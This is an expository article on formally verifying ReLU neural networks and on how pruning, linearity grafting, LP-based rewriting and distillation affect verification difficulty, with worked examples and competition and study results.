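# Converting neural networks into simpler forms for verification and small devices

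## What does it take to verify a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. After training, engineers often replace the network with something simpler, such as a smaller network, one with less precise numbers, a logic circuit, a decision tree or a short program. They do this because a simpler model fits on a chip with little memory and power, and because it may be easier to prove things about. Formal verification means proving that a model meets a precise requirement for every allowed input, or finding an input that violates the requirement, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. How much simplification helps with a proof depends on what makes the proof hard.

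### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Layer i multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix of weights Wᵢ, adds a vector of constants bᵢ (the biases) and applies an activation function σ to each entry:

hᵢ = σ(Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), with h₀ = x.

Each entry of a layer is a neuron. The last layer usually leaves out σ. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because a ReLU has two straight pieces, a network built from ReLUs is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions and, inside each region, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

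A specification is a precise statement that for every input in a set X, the network's output must lie in a set Y. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) describe such sets by linear inequalities and ask whether some allowed input leads to an output in a chosen target set. If the target set contains the forbidden outputs, any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves that the network meets the specification.

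The specification that researchers study most is local robustness. It responds to a discovery by Szegedy and colleagues, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recount: in even the most accurate image classifiers, changes to pixels too small for a person to notice could change the output radically. For an image x with correct class c and a permitted change of size ε, local robustness requires that

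f_c(x′) > f_k(x′) for every other class k and every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε in each pixel j.

Here f_k is the network's score for class k. The guarantee covers the neighbourhood of one image, so a test set of 10,000 images gives 10,000 separate specifications. Other specifications cover wider ranges of inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions.

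### A network small enough to check by hand

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input, two hidden neurons and an output that adds the two neurons' values. The specification is that the output is at most 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this from the network's weights. A person can easily see that f(x) is the absolute value |x|, which never exceeds 1 on this range, but the verifier has only the weights to work from.

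The approach that takes the least computation finds a range for each neuron in turn. Both neurons receive a number in [−1, 1], so each outputs a number in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this range doesn't prove the bound. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same x. A sum of 2 would require x to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other.

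Splitting on the sign of x restores the link between ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

The example also illustrates two properties of verifiers. A verifier is sound if it never proves a falsehood, and complete if it always settles the question given enough time. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound, because [0, 2] contains every possible output, but it is incomplete. Incomplete verifiers can greatly understate how robust a network is. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares several of them with a complete verifier on small classifiers of handwritten digits. The best incomplete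 result was less than half the true distance to the nearest misclassified image, so a network that is robust to changes of 0.1 might get a guarantee only up to 0.05. Under a time limit, a complete verifier also leaves some questions open.

### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the input set under study. A neuron whose input is always positive copies it, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero, so neither needs to be split into cases. An unstable neuron may need two cases, so n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ combinations, called activation patterns. That is about a thousand patterns for ten neurons and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

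That number is an upper limit. Both neurons in the |x| example are unstable, which could give four patterns, but only two occur when x ≠ 0. Many patterns are also impossible in real networks, but the verifier has to determine which ones.

Tjeng and colleagues timed verification on digit classifiers, with ε = 0.1. The timings are old, but their pattern is still instructive.

| Classifier | ReLU neurons | Unstable, on average | Mean time per image |
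|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a different kind of proven bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same design and differ only in their training, yet one took about 39 times as long to verify. The network that took longest to verify had only 500 neurons. The total number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Unstable neurons explain only part of the difference, because the verifier could also rule out more of the wrong classes early for the faster networks. For anyone simplifying a network to verify it, this suggests counting the unstable neurons removed as well as the weights.

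Some instances will stay hard because deciding whether any input violates a specification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues published a proof of the ReLU result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired flaws in both halves of it.

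One half of the proof shows that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the violating input as the certificate, but they didn't show that it would have few enough digits to write down quickly. Sälzer and Lange instead guess an activation pattern, which specifies whether each ReLU copies its input or outputs zero. An inequality for each ReLU keeps its input on the corresponding side of zero. The network is then affine, and together with the specification it forms a single linear program, a set of linear constraints that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

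The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the question whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. The encoding works as follows:

- The statement "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals 0 when all three inputs are 0 and equals 1 otherwise.
- The output adds up the clauses, so with m clauses it reaches m exactly when all of them are true.

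The formula (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D) becomes a network with four inputs, whose output reaches 3 at, for example, B = C = 1 and A = D = 0. But a network accepts any real number, and an input of 0.5 has no logical meaning. Sälzer and Lange therefore attach to each input the function ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½ and require it to be zero. This function is the |x| example shifted right and down by ½, and it equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The version in the 2017 proof also accepted values in between. With this correction, a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

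Verification remains hard even for drastically simplified networks. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification also remains hard when networks use few-bit numbers. A fixed cap on the number of ReLUs removes the hardness because it bounds the number of activation patterns. These results all concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be far easier to verify.

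### How verifiers search

One way to organise the cases is to hand them to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) deals with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be a neuron's input, y its output, and l and u proven limits with l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues describe the ReLU with one extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

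y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force the output y to be zero. If a = 1, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ z force y to equal the input z. Stable neurons don't need the variable a. The solver then searches for values that satisfy every neuron's constraints and violate the specification.

MILP solvers gain much of their speed by first letting a take any value between 0 and 1. In the |x| example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the output y of ReLU(x) must satisfy y ≤ a and y ≤ x + 1 − a. Adding the two gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2. The same steps for ReLU(−x) give y ≤ (1 − x)/2. The sum of the two outputs is therefore at most 1, which proves the specification without any case split. Speed also depends heavily on the limits l and u. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them over all possible images, instead of only those within ε of the image under test, the mean time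 on one classifier rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

Bound propagation reaches similar conclusions without a general solver. It computes, layer by layer, ranges that are sure to contain each neuron's value. Interval arithmetic is the crudest kind. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron's value above and below by affine functions of the network's input. At an unstable ReLU, it replaces the kink with straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). In the |x| example, this is again the bound (x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, leaving an upper bound of 1, compared with 2 from interval arithmetic.

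The minimum of an affine function ΣAⱼxⱼ + c is then easy to compute. If each input xⱼ lies within εⱼ of a centre x̂ⱼ, the minimum is ΣAⱼx̂ⱼ − Σ|Aⱼ|εⱼ + c. A graphics processor can compute these sums for many neurons at once. But every unstable neuron leaves some slack between its two lines. In a deep network the slack accumulates, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the property.

Branch and bound, the standard remedy, combines quick bounds with case splits:

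1. Compute bounds over the whole input set. If they prove the specification, stop.
2. Look for a counterexample, for instance by repeatedly adjusting an input towards a violation. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise split the problem in two. Either cut the input range, as in the |x| example, or take one unstable neuron and assume it active in one half and inactive in the other.
4. Bound each half afresh, discard any half that the new bounds prove, and split the rest again.

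Each split makes the bounds tighter. Once every neuron in a subproblem has a fixed state, a single linear program can solve it, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. The number of subproblems can still grow exponentially, and much current research tries to limit that growth. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses linear bounds the verifier has already computed to remove parts of the input range that cannot contain a counterexample. On some benchmarks this reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%. The method also updates bounds quickly. In one network with three hidden layers, a full recomputation could take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for the method's shortcut.

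### What verifiers could do in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The main track of the latest round had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The previous round had seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

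A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, came first with 2,344.0. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 2,278.6. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6.

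The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This share somewhat overstates what the field can do. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases), and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that benchmark, its share is 90.9%. The participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. However, the people who propose benchmarks sometimes filter out the easy instances, which lowers the share.

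Results on individual benchmarks show again how little size alone explains:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
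| 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks | 100–35,000 | 100 of 100 |

VGG16 was the largest network, and the winner solved every instance on it, but some of those specifications let only one pixel vary, while others varied all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers were much harder to verify, although they have roughly 1/2,000 as many parameters. Transformers mix their inputs through operations other than ReLU, and each of these needs its own approximation. ACT, a lower-placed tool, scored 200 out of 200 on the vision transformers, and Ladner and colleagues do not explain why. That benchmark's designers removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, so it is unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. The winner had no difficulty with the 3-SAT networks, which are built on the same principle as the hardness proof and were tested with up to 100 logical variables.

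A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of programming mistakes or rounding in its own arithmetic. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

### The simpler forms

Difficulty thus depends on the number of unstable neurons, the looseness of the bounds and the kinds of operation in the network. Simplification can act on each of these. The main options are:

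- **Pruning** sets weights to zero or removes neurons from a trained network.
- **Distillation** trains a simpler model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.
- **Quantisation** stores and computes a network's numbers with few bits.
- **Two-valued models** include binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations each take one of two values, and logic gate networks, which are learned circuits of two-input Boolean gates.
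- **Trees and programs** replace the network with a series of explicit tests or instructions.
- **Piecewise affine functions and polynomials** replace curved activation functions, or the whole network, with simpler formulas.

One way to use the simpler model is to put it in the product. The traffic-sign networks in the competition are of this type, since two-valued weights suit devices with little computing power and energy. A proof then applies to the model that will run, and the original matters only as a standard for accuracy. The simpler model can still violate its specification, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in all 36 instances it settled on those networks.

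Alternatively, the original network stays in the product and the simpler model is used only for the proof. This requires a residual bound, a proven upper limit on how far the two outputs can differ. Suppose a function g stands in for the network f of the worked example and differs from it by at most 0.2 anywhere on [−1, 1]. A proof that g never exceeds 1.3 then shows that f never exceeds 1.5. But the 0.2 bound is itself a claim about every input to f, so it needs its own proof. One competition benchmark, LinearizeNN, consists of such claims. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and a set of linear models approximates the network. For each instance, a tool must determine whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the linear model's output. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine of the 13 tools settled all 60 instances.

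## Does pruning make a network easier to verify?

Engineers mostly prune networks to save memory and computing time, but removing weights or neurons also leaves a verifier with less to analyse. Magnitude pruning, the standard method, assumes that the weights closest to zero matter least:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest, say 40% of them, to zero.
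3. Retrain the remaining weights to recover accuracy, keeping the zeros in place.

Steps 2 and 3 can be repeated in turn, with a few more weights removed each time. This kind of weight pruning removes individual connections, while neuron pruning removes whole neurons and all their connections. The difference matters for verification because a network with 90% of its weights at zero may have as many ReLUs as before, and any of them may still be unstable.

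### How pruning changes the bounds

The network in the |x| example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), had to stay at or below 1.5 on [−1, 1]. Removing its second neuron leaves g(x) = ReLU(x), and interval arithmetic gives g the range [0, 1], which proves the bound for g without a case split. This doesn't prove the bound for f, because f can exceed g by up to 1, as it does at x = −1, where f is 1 and g is 0. Proving the bound for f from this difference would require g to stay at or below 0.5, but g reaches 1 at x = 1.

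Pruning can tighten bounds even when it removes no neurons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain this with interval arithmetic in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* If the vector r gives how far each input to a layer can vary in either direction, the layer's weighted sums can vary by up to |W|r in either direction, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Setting a weight to zero can only reduce this amount.

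If a neuron has weights 1, −0.5 and 0.1, and each input can vary by 0.1 either way, its weighted sum can vary by 0.16 either way. With a midpoint of 0.155, the sum ranges from −0.005 to 0.315, so the neuron is unstable. Removing the smallest weight reduces the variation to 0.15. With the same midpoint, the sum then ranges from 0.005 to 0.305, so the neuron is stable.

Usually the midpoint moves too. With a midpoint of 0.18, the original neuron has a range of 0.02 to 0.34 and is stable. If its smallest weight contributes 0.05 to that midpoint, removing the weight changes the range to −0.02 to 0.28 and makes the neuron unstable. Retraining then changes all the remaining weights, and magnitude pruning does nothing to keep them small.

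Pruning can also make a network more sensitive to its input by removing a neuron that cancels another. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs zero for every x. Without its second neuron, it outputs ReLU(x), which rises as fast as x when x is positive.

### Fewer weights or fewer neurons

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared the two kinds of pruning on small classifiers of digits and clothing. To choose neurons for removal, they trained with a penalty that pushes each neuron's scale factor towards zero, then removed the neurons with the smallest factors. Three verifiers had 10 minutes for each robustness question, with ε = 0.1. These are the results for the smaller digit classifier:

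| Version | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | ERAN settled | MIPVerify settled | Marabou settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| 90% of weights removed | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Half of neurons removed | 55 | 27,804 | 97.5% | 17 | 15 | 5 |
| 75% of neurons removed | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 20 | 16 | 18 |

The weight-pruned network had little more than half as many weights as the 27-neuron network, yet all three verifiers settled fewer questions on it. MILP-based verifiers need a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable ReLU, and weight pruning leaves most of those ReLUs in place. According to the solver's logs, the neuron-pruned networks needed less than a quarter as many integer variables as the weight-pruned ones. But when ERAN only propagated bounds and didn't split cases, it was fastest on the weight-pruned network,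 taking 0.23 seconds per image compared with 0.40 on the 27-neuron network and 2.12 on the original, because its running time then depended on the amount of arithmetic.

A tool can settle a question with a counterexample as well as a proof, so these counts don't show that the pruned networks were more robust. Removing 75% of the neurons lowered a score for resistance to a simple attack from 0.322 to 0.170. Milder pruning did little to make a classifier twice as wide easier to verify. After half its neurons were removed, the three tools together settled one digit question.

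The very sparse matrices also caused numerical problems. Marabou sometimes reported at once that no counterexample existed, and MIPVerify returned values that weren't numbers. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as timeouts, but a user who trusted Marabou's answers would have taken them for proofs. The 10-minute failures occurred with tools from 2020, and verifiers now handle some networks with millions of weights, but whether pruning removes weights or neurons still matters for any verifier that splits cases.

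### Pruning for stability

Magnitude pruning reduces the number of unstable neurons only as a side effect, whereas Li and colleagues made stability part of the training objective. They measure a neuron's instability as −l·u, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on its input. A neuron with the range [−1, 1] scores 1, while one with the equally wide range [−0.1, 1.9] scores only 0.19, because a small shift would make it stable.

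Li and colleagues' training penalty is −tanh(1 + l·u/γ²), where tanh levels off for large values and γ is a learned scale factor that indicates how much the neuron matters. Dividing by γ² penalizes neurons most heavily when they are both unstable and unimportant. After each round of training, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. Sixteen rounds leave about 3% of the weights.

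They then measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 2/255. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network, and certified training minimises a proven bound on the network's error.

| Training | Pruning | Kept | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
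|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | None | All | 82.4% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial | By magnitude | 3% of weights | 62.2% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial | Whole channels (groups of neurons) | 35% of channels | 56.9% | 26.0% |
| Certified | None | All | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Certified | By magnitude | 13% of weights | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| Certified | By magnitude, with stability penalty | 21% of weights | 62.2% | 51.2% |

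After adversarial training, the largest gain in certified accuracy was 24.5 points, but it came with a 25.5-point drop in ordinary accuracy. The share of unstable neurons fell as pruning continued, which fits the proposed mechanism and also explains the drop. If every neuron were stable, the network would be a single affine function over the inputs in question, which can't separate complicated classes.

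After certified training, pruning raised both figures. Adding the stability penalty to magnitude pruning raised certified accuracy by only 1.1 points. With ε = 8/255, magnitude pruning gained 0.5 points without the penalty and 2.2 with it. The comparison also slightly favours pruning, because Li and colleagues verified every network in the pruning sequence and reported the best result. That result was chosen from up to 16 pruned networks tested on the same 200 images, while the original network had only one result.

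The same approach may also work for other kinds of input change. In *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) remove neurons by a related criterion. For networks that locate key points in images, they report better certified robustness to changes in brightness and contrast.

### Replacing a neuron with a straight line

Pruning a neuron removes the kink in its ReLU by making its output zero, but any straight line would remove the kink equally well. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces selected ReLUs with az + b, where z is the neuron's input and a and b are learned during training. Pruning is the special case in which a and b are both zero.

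In the |x| example, replacing ReLU(−x) with −x and doubling the weight on the other neuron gives 2ReLU(x) − x. This still equals |x| for every x, but the network now has one unstable neuron instead of two. A network with a single ReLU and no linear term can't reproduce |x|, because its output is constant on one side of the kink.

Chen and colleagues take an adversarially trained network and replace the neurons that are unstable on many images and have little effect on the output. They then retrain the whole network. Replacing half the neurons in a digit classifier cut the share of unstable neurons from 31.3% to 5.9%. Certified accuracy rose from 0.1% to 82.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.7%.

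Photographs were harder. One CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy rose from 1.3% to 39.1%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 62.2%. A network with 17 million parameters had exceeded the verifier's 48 gigabytes of graphics memory. After grafting, it reached 28.3% certified accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 90.7% to 62.6%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the kinks rather than from what replaces them. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues selected neurons in the same way but replaced them with zero. This raised certified accuracy from 37.4% to 48.4%, while replacing them with trained lines raised it to 50.4%.

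Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue that grafting helps because a straight line needs no approximation. They instead replace the neurons whose approximation does the most damage, scoring each neuron by multiplying the width of its range by its weights into the next layer. They aim to lower the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change near a given input.

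They claim in one lemma that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 never raises this constant. As stated, the lemma is false. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has a constant of 0 because its two terms cancel, and replacing the second ReLU with a line of slope 0 raises the constant to 1. The lemma may still hold for estimates of the constant that ignore cancellation, like those from bound propagation.

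On the 17-million-parameter network, Han and Kim's method reached 32.3% certified accuracy, against 9.4% for their reproduction of the 2022 method. Ordinary accuracy was near 79% for both. The reproduction kept far more ordinary accuracy than the original experiment had, so the 9.4% and the earlier 28.3% reflect different trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the new method reached 51.6%, against 48.1% for the old one, but it did worse than the old one on digits.

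Choosing neurons by score made little difference to certified accuracy. Grafting the highest-scoring neurons gave 52.0% and grafting the lowest-scoring gave 51.7%, a difference of three images in 1,000. On this network, the best certified training method that Han and Kim tested still had higher certified accuracy than grafting (58.3% compared with 51.6%), but its ordinary accuracy was lower (71.0% compared with 73.2%) and it took 184 minutes to train instead of 39.

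### Choosing the zeros by linear programming

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, don't retrain at all. Their Verification-Friendly Neural Networks come from a linear program that rewrites a trained network one layer at a time. The program makes the sum of the absolute values of the layer's weights and biases as small as possible, which drives many of them to exactly zero. It must also satisfy three conditions on every example in a validation set:

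- Each ReLU stays on the same side of zero as before.
- Each output of the layer stays within a set distance of its old value.
- The network still predicts the same, correct class.

The first condition makes the problem linear because it fixes which linear piece of each ReLU applies. The conditions cover only the validation examples, not the inputs around them, so local robustness still needs a separate proof.

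Two of the tests used medical recordings, with a separate small network for each patient. On brain recordings from 23 patients with epilepsy, a verifier proved robustness for up to 24 times as many samples as before pruning, while mean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. On heart recordings from 14 patients, it proved robustness for up to 34 times as many, and accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.0%. Such ratios can be misleading when the original count is close to zero. The largest in the paper, 76 times on a digit classifier, came from an increase from 1 to 76 images out of 200.

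Magnitude pruning did worse in the same tests. On the brain recordings, it cut accuracy to 68.4% at the same sparsity. Baninajjar and colleagues also examined nine public digit classifiers from which other researchers had removed 10% to 90% of the weights by magnitude. None was easier to verify than the unpruned original.

Rewriting one small digit classifier made it more robust as well as easier to analyse. Baninajjar and colleagues ran a complete verifier on 1,800 queries, one for each of nine wrong classes for each of 200 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. For the original network, the verifier found 41 proofs and 805 counterexamples, and 954 queries timed out. For the rewritten network, it found 1,237 proofs and 275 counterexamples, and 288 queries timed out. In 269 cases, the original had a counterexample and the rewritten network provably had none, so a proof about the rewritten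 network would be false of the original.

### A bound that pruning cannot worsen

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. They prove a general limit on how much reward the network can lose when an adversary alters its observations by up to ε. The limit is proportional to a product with one factor per layer. Each factor measures the size of that layer's weights, for instance as the square root of the sum of their squares. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any factor, so pruning can't raise the limit.

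The title overstates this result, because pruning can lower the bound while making the network more sensitive. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), each of the two layers has size √2, so the bound is their product, 2. Setting the second neuron's output weight to zero lowers the bound to about 1.4 but raises the network's true sensitivity from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes that the other weights stay fixed, and retraining can enlarge them. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the bound can be loose.

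Another theorem shows that a pruned network's shortfall in reward under attack is at most the sum of three terms: the unpruned network's shortfall without an attack, the loss from changing its weights, and a limit on how much reward the adversary can remove. Pruning increases the loss from changing the weights but lowers the limit on the adversary's damage, so an intermediate amount of pruning may be best.

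That level depended on the task. The experiments used three simulated robots and measured robustness as reward under four kinds of attack, without formal verification. For the one-legged hopper, robustness rose until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which normal performance declined. The half-cheetah kept its normal performance up to about 70% pruning. The two-legged walker's robustness rose at first but collapsed beyond 50%. At the best pruning levels, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned network.

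### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a different seed gives a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects verification. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, identical except for the seed, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They also trained ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. They then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 test images per network.

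The digit networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their verification results varied much more. At a radius of 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for 54.3 of the 100 images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9. It proved robustness for 83 more images on the best network than on the worst. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 at five of the six radii and 11.8 at the other.

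Part of the spread on digits comes from the choice of radius. The average falls from 81.6 proven images at 0.006 to 22.3 at 0.008, so a slightly more robust network can gain dozens of proofs. But the networks also differ consistently across digit images. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the number of proofs in one half correlated with the number in the other at 0.966 or higher. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on another.

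Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. The largest gains in those papers range from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are unconvincing, which goes a little too far. A gain smaller than the spread between networks can still be real if researchers average over enough seeds, because the standard error of the difference between two averages of n networks is the standard deviation times √(2/n). Le and Cao also used ordinary training, while much of the work they criticise uses certified training, which may vary less. Still, readers can't tell whether a gain is real without repeated runs or error bars.

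Le and Cao make no claim about pruning, but their figures can be used to estimate how large its effect would have to be to distinguish it from chance. If a researcher compared ten pruned digit networks with ten unpruned ones at radius 0.007, and the standard deviation was 28.9 points in both groups, the standard error of the difference would be 28.9 × √(2/10), or about 12.9 points. A gain of 5 points could then easily be due to chance, while a fall of 40 points, about three times the standard error, would be hard to explain that way.

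The earlier studies offer less protection against lucky seeds:

| Study | Networks per setting | Spread given with the main results | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | One | None | 19 or 20 |
| Li and colleagues, adversarial training | One | None | 200 |
| Li and colleagues, certified training | Five seeds, averaged | None | 200 |
| Chen and colleagues | One result, seeds not stated | None | 1,000 |
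| Han and Kim | One result, seeds not stated | None | 1,000 |
| Baninajjar and colleagues, medical data | One per patient (23 and 14) | Variance between patients | Differs by patient |
| Pedley and colleagues | Five seeds | Standard errors | Simulated runs |

The gains reported in *Verification-Friendly Neural Networks* are the best supported. Each rewritten network is derived from one original without new random training, so the two share a seed and its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. Baninajjar and colleagues also found the improvement in all six digit classifiers they tested for this purpose, using two verifiers.

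The large gains after adversarial training are probably real too, though they trade accuracy for provability. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the unpruned networks had certified accuracies of 1.5% to 2.0% on three datasets, and all nine pruning methods raised them to at least 14%. Grafting raised several networks from about 1% or less to between 38% and 82%. Differences between random seeds could produce this pattern only if they were very large and went in the same direction each time. Guidotti and colleagues found a similar result for heavy neuron pruning. In all four combinations of network and dataset, ERAN settled at most one question before pruning and 19 or 20 after.

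The 8.2-point gain after certified training is less certain. With five seeds on each side, if the standard deviation were 5 points, the standard error would be 3.2 points and the gain would probably be real. If the standard deviation were 11.8 points, the highest on the Mars images, the standard error would be 7.5 points and the gain could easily be due to chance. Some benefit is likely because there were gains on all three datasets, but its size is uncertain. Smaller differences could disappear or reverse with other seeds, such as the 1.1 points from the stability penalty, the 2 points from grafting lines instead of zeros, and the 3.5 points between the two grafting methods on the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

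## Can a small network trained to imitate a large one be verified instead?

In distillation, the student is a separate model from its teacher, so the designer can choose the student's layers and training to suit a verifier, whereas a pruned network keeps most of the original's design. A student can also be a decision tree or a program, but the methods below all produce neural networks.

### Soft targets and temperature

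Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil described the basic method in 2006. They ran unlabelled examples through a large collection of models, recorded the outputs and trained one small network to reproduce them. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that such networks were often as accurate as the whole collection, with a thousandth of the parameters.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why a teacher's outputs can be more useful than the correct labels. A label gives only the right class, while the teacher's outputs, called soft targets, also give a probability for each wrong one. For example, a picture of a BMW is far more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot.

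In a well-trained teacher, most of the wrong-class probabilities are too close to zero to influence training. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a temperature T. If the teacher's raw scores (its logits) are v₁, v₂ and so on, the soft target for class i is

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T).

Ba and Caruana use logits of 10, 20 and 30 as an example. At different temperatures, they give these soft targets:

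| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |

The ranking stays the same, but at higher temperatures the student can learn that class 2 is more plausible than class 1. The student's probabilities q come from its own logits in the same way. Training then minimises

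(1 − α)·(−log q_c) + α·T²·Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

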